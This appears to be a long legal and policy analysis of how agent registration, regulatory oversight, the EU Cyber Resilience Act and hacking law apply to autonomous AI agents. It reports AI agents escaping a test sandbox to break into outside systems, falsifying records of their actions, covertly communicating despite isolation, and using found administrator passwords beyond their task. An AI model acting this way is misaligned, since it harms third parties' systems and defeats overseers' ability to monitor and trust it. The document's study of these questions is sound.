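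The records don't include everything. The administrator's password that the coding agent found in a settings file, for example, would not appear among the agent's permissions. An inspection should therefore include a search for credentials the agent could reach. The penetration-testing agent is a harder case because its job is to acquire access that nobody has recorded. Its tier would have to reflect every machine listed in its contract.

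### Splitting one agent into several

Suppose the retail company divides its coding agent into three parts. One searches the internet and can't change anything. Another writes code on a machine with no network connection. The last runs finished scripts on the live database and makes no decisions. Each might qualify for a low tier if the company filed it separately, yet together they can carry a malicious instruction from a web page to the customers' orders.

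*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act has a similar gap. If a deployer links several providers' systems, the whole chain has no provider and nobody has to assess the combination. The Commission's draft guidelines would treat linked agents together only if they serve a high-risk purpose, and ordinary software work is not one.

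A regulator could instead add up the permissions of all agents that pass work to one another. Applied without exceptions, this would penalise good security, such as keeping the agent that reads strangers' emails apart from the one that holds the company card. Whether agents are counted together should depend on what they can send each other. If the email reader can send only a date and a price in fixed fields, hidden instructions have almost no way through, and it is fair to file the two agents separately. If it can send free text, the two are effectively one agent. Somebody also has to test the separation, because in July OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate.

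### Registration that works at run time

A register of agents could expose both kinds of evasion, but by itself it would do little to control what an agent does. Blycha and colleagues propose a system in which every registered agent answers to an identified person or company and carries a digital legal instrument. Software checks this instrument while the agent runs, taking account of the legislation and court decisions in force at the time of each act. The agent's authority can also be revoked.

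The check on the coding agent would happen when it tried to log in to the database. Existing protocols can show that an agent has technical access, and the instrument would add whether it is authorised. If the instrument covered only the test server, the software would refuse the login even though the administrator's password was valid. Registration would also reveal when a company had split an agent, since all three parts would appear under that company.

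The proposal depends on servers turning away unregistered agents. Like China's planned register, it would do little about an agent that logs in with stolen credentials. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits and empirical validation among the open questions. Honest companies do lose track of their own agents, and registration would probably help most with that problem rather than with crime.

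### Who would be watching?

Under the EU AI Act, the deployer and the provider are the first to monitor a high-risk agent in operation. National market surveillance authorities and the Commission's AI Office divide public supervision between them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate this division and could delay intervention. If the recruitment agent went wrong, for example, the cause could be the model, the software around it or a tool the deployer had connected, and each authority could reasonably think the case belonged to the other.

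Gardhouse and colleagues also find that governments struggle to provide the technical expertise and money that the work requires. Occasional oversight doesn't give regulators the tools to track what agents do and intervene. Regulators mostly see what companies report or hand over on request, usually after the event.

Regulators with direct access would have too many transcripts to read themselves. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The second search found the same four cases and no others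 of similar severity. Reading the flagged transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 85 years of full-time work. A regulator would also have to rely on an AI model to read them, preferably not the one under investigation.

Public testers can also lose capacity suddenly. After the incident with Mythos 5, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its evaluations around 1 October, after several teams worked on the changes with Britain's cybersecurity agency. A law that required a public test before every release would need a plan for periods when the tester can't run it.

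The problem extends well beyond Europe. Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they assessed were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### How far do existing rules reach?

Darapaneni and colleagues scored six regimes in October 2026 on how far they reach into each part of an AI system's work. A 0 means that no provision reaches it, a 1 that only indirect rules or voluntary guidance do, and a 2 that a general duty does. A 3 requires a specific, enforceable duty. These are their scores for the two parts that matter most here:

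| Regime | Agent: reasoning and delegated authority | Action: what the system does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 0 | 1 |
| India's data protection act and rules | 0 | 0 |
| NIST's voluntary risk framework (US) | 1 | 1 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard | 1 | 1 |
| China | 0 | 1 |
| US federal and state law | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.8 |

By comparison, rules on source data and on models each averaged 2.3. To illustrate the gap, Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a system that reads chest X-rays at an Indian clinic and may order further tests without a doctor. It books a test for a patient whose file says she declines further testing. The company could have obeyed every applicable rule, and none would have prevented or recorded the mistake.

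The scores are the paper's interpretation of the laws, and readers are invited to change a score and recalculate. China's 0 for agents is a good one to change because it doesn't account for the Implementation Opinions of May 2026. Non-binding guidance earns a 1 on the paper's scale, which would raise the average to 0.5, though coverage would still be thin.

### Would independent audits help?

Outside auditors could supply expertise that regulators lack, but their work depends on the terms they are given. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement, using ordinary programming access and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

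METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep that evidence from competitors. METR had the right to disclose the removal, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

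Both projects dealt with AI research, not with agents' access to networks. Still, they suggest that an audit law should settle in advance what the auditor can access, who controls the final text, and how the full evidence can reach a regulator confidentially. Audits of permissions would be easier to arrange because a list of accounts reveals fewer trade secrets than a laboratory's research methods, and an auditor can check the list faster than they can interpret a model's behaviour.

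### Open-weight models and resilience

These controls are weakest for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall the copies, watch their use or stop users from weakening the safeguards. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. If the gap stays at its current level, restricting a closed model delays the spread of its abilities by about half a year. That is enough time for defenders to repair many known flaws, if they get access to the model first and use it.

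A tier can still bind a company that runs an open model, because regulators can find the company and it controls the agent's permissions. Criminals will ignore the tier, which is the best argument for the position of Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan. Their November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, calls societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

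On a network, resilience means measures such as cancelling exposed credentials, keeping backups and separating important machines from the rest. These work regardless of who runs the attacking agent or which tier it belongs to. Cancelling exposed credentials would have closed one of the ways into Hugging Face in July. Falling prices also help defenders. An attempt costs around $50 in computing, so a small hospital could afford to have a penetration-testing agent attack its network every month.

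But organisations are also often slow to improve their security, and attackers don't have to wait for them. Stronger controls alone may not be enough, since they didn't keep GPT-6.2 Astra out of Zero Energy, although no security team was defending that network. Relying on resilience also shifts the burden to potential victims. This may be unavoidable with criminals and open models, but it is a poor choice when a known company is running the agent, because one secure sandbox at OpenAI would have protected Hugging Face and every other possible target.

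## Can product cybersecurity law cover agents?

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets minimum security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. It covers products for almost any purpose, except a few with their own rules, such as cars and medical devices. A coding agent can therefore fall under it even though software development isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list. Agents create difficulties for the law both because some are products it regulates and because attackers can use agents to find flaws in the other products it covers.

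### What the law requires

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware that is supplied commercially and whose expected use includes a connection to a device or network. The definition also covers remote data processing if the manufacturer developed the software for it, or had it developed, and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it.

Before the first sale, the manufacturer must assess the product's security risks. Depending on that assessment, the product must have secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, a record of relevant internal activity and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Most manufacturers can carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Products listed as "important", such as password managers and firewalls, or "critical", such as smartcards, face stricter procedures.

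After the sale, the manufacturer must test the product regularly, fix flaws without delay and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. A manufacturer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The manufacturer must also report two kinds of event to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

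| Step | Flaw that an attacker is exploiting | Severe incident affecting the product's security |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Within one month after the 72-hour notification |

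If the maker of the coding agent learned at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December that criminals were exploiting a flaw in its approval check, the early warning would be due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the company released a fix on 14 December, the final report would be due within 14 days, by 28 December. That period would not start until a fix or workaround was available, though the response team could ask for an interim report.

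The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and extend to products that were already on the market. Three days later, Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the online reporting platform was live. The security requirements apply from 11 December 2027. A product that reaches the market before then has to meet them only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. In December 2026, the maker of an agent must therefore report an exploited flaw but has no duty under the Act to build the agent securely.

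### Which agents are products?

The Commission adopted guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, but national authorities will probably follow it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the Act covers software only if the manufacturer supplies it in a form that users can run themselves, for example by downloading it. Software that runs remotely is usually outside the Act. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, notes that a website can still come under the Act if it supports the functions of a covered product.

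For the three example agents, the result depends on how the provider delivers them:

| Agent | Covered | Usually not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | The employee installs it as an app, in which case the maker's own servers behind the app count too | The employee opens it as a website |
| Coding agent | The retail company installs it on its developers' computers | It runs entirely on the provider's servers |
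| Penetration-testing agent | The security firm buys it as installed software | The firm built it for its own use and sells only the test |

An installed agent often relies on a hosted model. The Act counts the model as part of the product, as remote data processing, if the agent's maker developed it, but excludes a model rented from another company because someone else designed and developed that service. An agent's most important component can therefore fall outside the product when the maker replaces its own model with a rented one, although the maker should still consider its dependence on an outside model in its risk assessment.

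Hosted agents come under a different EU law, the NIS2 Directive, which requires organisations in important sectors to manage the risks to their networks and services. According to the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 applies to cloud computing, including software that customers use as a service, if the provider is at least medium-sized. A large company that offers the office assistant as a website must therefore protect its servers. A three-person firm with the same product would normally be too small for NIS2, and if it offered no app, it could be outside both laws.

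Open-source agents are also exempt from the main duties unless their developers make money from them. But some organisations that support commercially important open-source projects must report exploited flaws, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). The Act does not cover an agent that its developer never supplies to anyone, so it would not have applied to the unreleased prototype in the July attack.

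A coding agent can also affect a manufacturer's duties through the code it writes. Nannini and colleagues list the Act among the laws that apply to coding agents when the agents' code goes into products with digital elements. If the retail company sold a shopping app that its agent had written, the company would be responsible for the app's security, including any flaws the agent introduced.

### A secure agent can still do harm

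The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. An office assistant's tendency to obey instructions hidden in an email fits this definition well. Orrick explains that the manufacturer must judge the remaining risk by the Act's standard, not by its own risk tolerance, strategy or costs. If the available measures aren't enough, it may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose. This is stricter than the TADL release gate, where a responsible party can accept the remaining risk.

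The coding agent that finds an administrator's password is a different case. Nobody has attacked the agent, the password is valid, and the database works as intended when it accepts the login. The agent has looked for another way to finish its task, as it normally does, so there may be no flaw to repair. The Act can require the agent to be secure, but it barely covers harm that the agent's normal operation causes to others.

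The reporting rules have the same limit. An incident affects a product's security if it impairs the product's ability to protect data or functions, and an agent that copies a stranger's files with a valid password may not be impaired. Under the Act, the duty to report an exploited flaw depends on reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. If a runaway agent broke into a company through a flaw in its router, the router's manufacturer might argue that nobody had acted maliciously. The manufacturer should still report the flaw, because criminals could use it the same way.

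Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers begin with an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. A good inventory would include the owner of the database. The Act's risk assessment partly overlaps with this inventory because it must consider the product's surroundings and foreseeable uses, but its purpose is to secure the product.

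Some provisions do protect outsiders. A product must minimise its negative impact on the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. This could cover an agent that overloads a server or takes down a shop by deleting its database, but not one that copies files without disrupting the service, as in the Medicare breach. Another provision limits the data a product processes to what its purpose requires, which might oblige the coding agent to ignore a password it does not need. Article 57 also lets authorities order changes to a fully compliant product, or its withdrawal, but only after someone notices that it presents a significant cybersecurity risk and endangers, for example, the services of essential organisations.

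The Act also regulates retirement somewhat more than the AI Act does. Users must be able to erase their data and settings permanently, and the instructions must explain how to decommission the product securely. But the Act doesn't require anyone to cancel the agent's accounts on other systems.

#### New passwords and new models

If the retail company gives its coding agent the password to the live order database, the Act requires no new assessment, because the company has changed only how it uses the product and a substantial modification is a change to the product itself. However, the maker should have foreseen that customers would connect a coding agent to databases and considered this in the original risk assessment.

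A new model is more likely to count as a substantial modification. According to Orrick, a software update can qualify if it changes the intended purpose, significantly alters the risk profile or affects compliance with the security requirements. A more capable model could alter the risk profile significantly even if the agent's interface and advertising stayed the same.

#### A possible category for agents

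The Act has its own tiers, based on a product's core function. None of the three agents clearly belongs on the list of important products, but an agent sold to manage networks probably does, because the list includes network management systems.

The Commission can add categories to this list. One criterion is that a product has a function that could disrupt, control or damage a large number of other products through direct manipulation. An agent with administrator rights over a company's network fits this description fairly well. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission can add high-risk uses only within eight existing areas. However, adding agents to the list would change only how manufacturers have to prove that their agents are secure, without requiring the agents to leave other people's systems alone.

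### Agents as attackers

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, sets aside agents as products and considers what they do to everything else. The paper praises the Act for requiring a process for managing flaws, since no manufacturer can promise software without any. But it argues that this process makes sense only if four things are true:

| Premise | What relies on it | What agents change | Verdict |
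|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws takes scarce human skill | Handling flaws in order of risk | Manufacturers face far more flaws than before | Bends |
| A manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws when it goes on sale | The conformity assessment | A hidden flaw may be cheap to find a week later | Breaks |
| Exploitation is rare and easy to recognise | The duty to report exploited flaws | Automated attacks become constant, or leave fewer traces | Breaks |
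| Fixes arrive before most attacks | The duty to fix flaws without delay | Attackers can use a new flaw within hours | Breaks |

A rule "bends" if authorities can keep it working by reinterpreting existing duties. It "breaks" if following it perfectly would still produce a certificate that gives little information about how secure the product is.

There is good evidence against the first premise. In the final of a US government competition in August 2025, AI systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers planted, and 18 real ones that nobody knew about, for roughly $152 a task. Mayoral-Vilches thinks the Act can still work under these conditions because it lets manufacturers deal with the most dangerous flaws first and document their reasons.

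In the paper's own data, EPSS, a common score for predicting exploitation, was low for nearly half of the flaws that attackers exploited fastest. In recent years, attackers have also exploited severe and mild flaws about equally quickly. If manufacturers can't tell which flaws are urgent, the first premise may be closer to failing than Mayoral-Vilches allows.

The argument about the third premise is weaker. Constant probing doesn't trigger the duty to report, because looking for a flaw isn't the same as exploiting one. Agents that leave fewer traces are a more serious concern, and some of OpenAI's agents did falsify records of their actions in July. Even so, Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The reporting duty is also less than three months old, so there is little evidence of whether it works.

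### How quickly do attackers use a flaw?

The evidence on the fourth premise comes mainly from Zero Day Clock, a public website that measures the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first known exploit. Mayoral-Vilches reproduces the site's data on 3,549 flaws as they stood on 1 July 2026, and repeats the analysis with 1,632 records from ENISA's European vulnerability database:

| Year of disclosure | Median time, Zero Day Clock | Median time, European database |
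|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 days | Unreliable |
| 2021 | 68 days | 202 days |
| 2023 | 5.3 days | 5 days |
| 2025 | 0 days | Under 10 days |

In the Zero Day Clock data, the share of flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19% in 2018 to 54% in 2025.

The median of zero covers only flaws known to have been exploited, which are fewer than 1% of those disclosed, so it does not mean that attackers immediately exploit half of all flaws. The data also leave out every flaw that a manufacturer repaired in time to prevent an attack. Because the site records whole days, an exploit that appears several hours after disclosure counts as zero days.

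Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges these limits, but the comparison between years is also skewed because recent flaws have had less time to be exploited. A flaw disclosed in 2025 had been public for at most 18 months when the data were collected, so its recorded delay could not yet be as long as the 2018 median. Later exploits of recent flaws will raise the recent figures. This can't explain most of the fall, though, because every flaw from 2023 had been public for at least two and a half years, and the median for that year was already down to about five days.

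The European database adds little independent support, because 1,628 of its 1,632 records also appear in the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. That catalogue opened in November 2021, which inflates the delays for flaws disclosed earlier that year.

Most of the fall happened before capable agents existed, as Mayoral-Vilches also points out, so the data show that manufacturers have little time, but not that agents caused this. According to the paper, agents remove whatever time was left. The Act partly addresses this by requiring automatic security updates by default where suitable. These updates can deliver a finished fix within hours, but they can't help with a flaw that attackers find before the manufacturer does.

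### The camera that nobody changed

The second premise matters most for certification. In the paper's example, a manufacturer assesses an ordinary internet-connected camera in January 2028, finds no known exploitable flaw and puts it on sale. The code contains a hidden error. In February somebody releases an agent that can find such errors for about $100 an attempt, and by March criminals are taking over the cameras, even though the software has not changed.

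The original assessment was honest, and no one has modified the camera, so the Act doesn't require a new assessment. The camera keeps its CE marking, the label by which the manufacturer declares that it meets EU requirements. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that the Act has no mechanism to account for attackers' growing abilities.

This conclusion goes too far, because several duties respond to such changes:

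- The manufacturer must update its risk assessment and technical documentation during the support period.
- It must keep testing the camera. Orrick reports that, under the Commission's guidance, repeating the same tests isn't enough, and the manufacturer must review whether new threats call for different ones.
- Once it has reason to believe that the camera no longer meets the requirements, it must immediately correct the problem, or withdraw or recall the camera.
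- If an outside body has examined and approved the design, that body must follow the state of the art and decide whether new developments call for further investigation.

The wording of the main requirement also helps, because a product must be "made available" without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and the Act uses that term for every commercial supply, not only the first. On its face, this means that a shop that sold an unrepaired camera in April, after the flaw had become known, would be supplying a non-compliant product.

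So a manufacturer that ignored the new agent in February would probably breach its duties. But part of the objection is still important, because the Act sets no fixed interval for tests, and if the manufacturer assessed the camera itself, no outsider has to check whether the tests are keeping up with new agents. A buyer in March sees the same CE marking as a buyer in January, and the marking doesn't show when anyone last tried to break into the camera.

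### Should agents keep the certificate current?

Mayoral-Vilches proposes continuous conformity, in which a certificate would show that an agent was constantly defending a product, rather than that the product was secure on one date. Under human supervision, the agent would keep attacking the product with current methods, work out which flaws had become exploitable, and help to repair them at machine speed.

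Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, a company that develops such agents. A law requiring manufacturers to keep one running would create a large market for its products. The best evidence in the paper comes from a test of one of those products, the Robot Immune System. An attacking agent achieved 79% of its objectives against an undefended humanoid robot and 14% against the same robot with the system installed. On a robotic lawn mower, its success fell from 75% to 8%.

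These are large differences, but the comparison doesn't test the proposal well. Every unit of the humanoid robot shared the same built-in encryption keys, and the mower had a debugging service that anyone could use without logging in. The paper calls the undefended robots conformant, but both would probably fail the Act's requirements for secure default settings and access control. The Robot Immune System also combines its agent with a firewall and other conventional protections, so the results don't show how much the agent contributed. A fairer test would add only the agent to a fully updated robot that met the Act's requirements.

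An earlier study that Mayoral-Vilches co-wrote suggests more modest benefits. In 23 contests between AI attackers and defenders, defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws, while attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. When the defenders also had to keep their services running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. If attack and defence are about equal, a buyer can't assume that a camera is safe just because it is certified as defended by an agent.

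The remedy would also put another powerful agent in every product. The defender needs extensive permissions to rotate keys, close services and install repairs, and an attacker who took over one supplier's defender could reach all its customers' devices. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that the defender could be attacked, but leaves that problem to other research.

Two of the paper's other recommendations are easier to support because they don't require anyone to buy an agent. The first is that manufacturers test their products against a regularly updated description of what attackers can do. The second is that products be assessed again whenever attackers' abilities change substantially. A manufacturer could meet both with its own staff, an outside tester or an agent from any supplier.

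The EU could introduce part of this without amending the Act. Manufacturers that rely on an official technical standard must take account of changes to it for products still in production. If the standards bodies added a baseline of current attack methods to those standards and revised it every year, a camera still in production with an unchanged design would face a harder test each year. Cameras already in people's homes would still depend on the duties to test and update. If manufacturers printed the date of the last successful test next to the CE marking or showed it on their websites, buyers would have information the marking now lacks.

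### Voluntary guidance on permissions

Official guidance for organisations that run agents deals more directly with valid credentials and excessive access. Australia's limits on what an agent may do alone, or Singapore's rule on access, could have stopped the coding agent from using the administrator's password, but neither country's guidance is binding.

Britain's code of practice and the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, are voluntary too. The proposals on agent security submitted to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation impose no duties either.

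EU countries can make some of this advice compulsory. The recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act confirm that governments may set additional security requirements for how organisations covered by NIS2 use digital products. A government could therefore require hospitals and power companies to give each agent its own narrow credentials and to cancel those credentials when they stop using the agent. Such a rule would regulate the deployer, who controls the permissions, and could cover both hosted and installed agents. Companies outside NIS2, probably including the retail company with the coding agent, could still ignore the advice.

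## Does hacking law apply when no person chose the break-in?

Hacking law, unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, can cover an agent that nobody supplies as a product, and a victim doesn't have to show that the agent was defective. But the main hacking laws apply only if a person intended to gain access, and in July nobody at OpenAI had decided to break into Hugging Face.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

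The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), whose official text is on govinfo. Its broadest offence applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from any "protected computer", which in practice means almost any machine on the internet. The prosecutor must show that a person accessed the computer, lacked authorisation, acted intentionally and obtained information.

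Other offences concern damage, which means impairing data or systems or making them unavailable. The U.S. Code (2008) makes it a crime to knowingly send a program or command and intentionally cause damage. It is also a crime to access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage, but the access itself must still be intentional.

Victims can sue under subsection (g) if a violation caused them damage or loss, usually of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the cost of investigating a break-in, so a company in Hugging Face's position could reach $5,000 quickly. But the victim must still prove a violation, including intent. The subsection also bars claims for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware, so a victim can't use it to sue over a badly designed sandbox.

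### What counts as authorisation?

The leading case is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia took money to look up a number plate in a police database that he was entitled to use only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA “Exceeds Authorized Access” Issue* (2021) explains that the phrase covers people who enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but not people who enter permitted areas for a bad reason. The court called this "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", as quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*. The court left open whether a contract or policy can close a gate, or only a technical barrier can.

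For the coding agent, the question is therefore which areas the developer may enter. If the developer has access to the order database, an agent that reads it unnecessarily probably doesn't exceed that access. If only the administrator has access, the developer may not enter the database, even if the agent finds the administrator's password in a settings file.

### Intent in British and international law

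Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires intent. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) sets out the basic offence in section 1, which a person commits by causing a computer to perform a function, intending to secure access to a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. Starting an agent easily counts as causing a computer to perform a function. The intent needn't concern a particular machine, so telling an agent to get into any bank it can is enough. The obstacle is the requirement that the person know the access is unauthorised. The Act's further offences of recklessly impairing a computer and of risking serious damage also apply only to a person who knows that the act is unauthorised.

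The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty that the United States, Britain and most European countries have joined, requires members to criminalise intentional access to computer systems "without right". Article 12 extends liability to companies, for example when a manager's poor supervision allows somebody under the company's authority to commit an offence for its benefit. A laboratory's failure to supervise its AI agents is similar, but under Article 12 the offender must be a human being. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which governments began signing in October 2025, also requires intent.

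### Four situations

The table applies the American elements. The last column matters mainly for civil claims and the damage offences.

| Situation | Access by a person | No authorisation | Intent | Damage or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person orders an attack | Met | Met | Met | Usually met |
| A user lends an agent a valid login against a website's wishes | Met for the user; probably missing for the agent's developer | Doubtful | Met for the access; doubtful for its being unauthorised | Doubtful |
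| An authorised test strays outside its scope | Met | Met for the machine outside the scope | Doubtful | Depends on what the agent does there |
| An agent intrudes without being told to | Doubtful | Met | Missing, unless somebody knew | Usually met |

Hacking law is easy to apply when a person orders the attack. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) describe JadePuffer, a case from July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself. Anyone who deliberately starts such an operation has used a tool to commit a crime, even if they don't know which flaw the agent will exploit.

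### Valid logins and unwelcome agents

The leading dispute about borrowed logins is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's equivalent law, and a district court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

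Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). According to a summary on Mondaq, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords with that third party. The court found that continuing to access the platform after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised.

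On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit nevertheless lifted the injunction against Perplexity. Its central finding was that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the court reasoned that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or company, and that the assistant was a tool. Because Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution, the court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It reached the same result under the Californian law.

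On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court turned down Amazon's latest request on 10 September. The August ruling stands, but it decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win these two claims. The case has gone back to the district court, and the appeals judges expressly left open other claims and other uses of agents.

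EFF, a digital-rights group, considers the ruling legally and technically right because users operate the tool. The technical side is more complicated, because Perplexity's servers determine the clicks used to buy what the user has chosen. The assistant sends them screenshots from the user's computer, and they send back instructions for navigating the site, according to a passage of the opinion quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). The result could differ for an agent that runs entirely on its provider's servers and logs in from there, which looks more like the Power Ventures service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, expects courts to examine closely how much a provider does for its users, with no clear line at which the provider becomes the one who accesses the site.

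The ruling helps developers more than users. A footnote preserves Amazon's ability to control access through its customer terms of service. An employee whose office AI assistant books travel on a site that bans agents could therefore face a breach-of-contract claim. A hacking charge is less likely, since *Power Ventures* also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

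### When a penetration test strays

A client can agree to a penetration test only for systems it controls. Suppose an AI agent running the test searches the client's network and finds an employee's password for a supplier's ordering portal. The agent logs in to the portal and downloads a price list. The supplier never agreed to the test, so the client's contract doesn't authorise the access.

The security firm meant the agent to break into computers, but only those listed in the contract. In Britain, if the firm honestly believed that every target was listed, it didn't know the access was unauthorised, and a section 1 charge would fail. An American prosecutor would have similar difficulty proving that the firm meant to access a computer without authorisation. The position changes if the specialist sees the login on the screen and lets the agent carry on, because a person has then chosen to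 continue an intrusion.

Happe and colleagues explain that this problem was smaller with older tools because a tester could list a scanner's possible actions in advance and set its targets in the configuration. An agent chooses its own actions, and their effects are open-ended. As well as machines and dates, a contract for an agent should therefore specify which credentials the agent may use and require it to stop when a password gives it access to somebody else's system. The software should enforce both rules.

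Even a government tester can end up in this position, as Britain's AI Security Institute did in July. The agents targeted outsiders who hadn't consented, and the institute's good purpose was no substitute for their consent. Lack of intent and knowledge protects its staff from the section 1 offence, as long as nobody knew what the agents were doing and let them continue.

Selling testing agents can also be illegal. In Britain, it is an offence to supply a hacking tool believing that it is likely to be used in a computer crime. The Budapest Convention's corresponding offence exempts tools intended for authorised testing. A provider that checks its customers is unlikely to break either rule, but one that advertises the same agent on a criminal forum risks prosecution.

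### When nobody ordered the intrusion

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that what OpenAI's agents did in July would have been a crime if a person had knowingly done it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the legal difficulty is that no individual directed the activity. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) write in *AI Gone Rogue* that Anthropic's incidents raise the same issue.

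Schneier on Security asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI, and how the attack differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of control. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released that self-copying program in 1988, and it disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction under the CFAA even though he hadn't meant to cause the damage. But he had meant the worm to enter computers he had no right to use. OpenAI meant its agents to attack practice targets in a sandbox, and that difference probably decides the question under current law.

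It is also unclear who accessed Hugging Face's servers. The Ninth Circuit attributed the shopping assistant's access to the user who directed it. OpenAI both developed and used its agents, so by the same reasoning their access could be attributed to OpenAI, but nobody there had directed them to Hugging Face.

#### The Californian test case

A lawsuit may produce an answer under Californian law. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI for unfair competition, relying on the state's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), that law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system "or causes" it to be accessed. The words "or causes" fit a company that starts an agent, but the company must still have acted knowingly.

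Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST attributes knowledge to both the agents and OpenAI's employees or officers. The claim about the agents conflicts with the Ninth Circuit's view of an agent as a tool. Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but if an agent is a tool, its transcript isn't evidence of what a person knew. A California court could disagree, because a federal court's reading of state law doesn't bind it.

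The claim about employees rests on actual knowledge or "willful blindness", which the US Supreme Court has defined as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. OpenAI's staff investigated the alert of 27 June before they let the test continue. Continuing may have been careless or even reckless, but staff who investigated the warning weren't obviously avoiding confirmation. LASST has a stronger argument about the later decision to resume evaluations. According to the complaint, agents took administrator control of an internal software tool on 26 June, OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July, and the evaluations resumed two days later. If staff had understood by then that the agents were likely to get out and enter other companies' systems, the decision to resume would look much worse.

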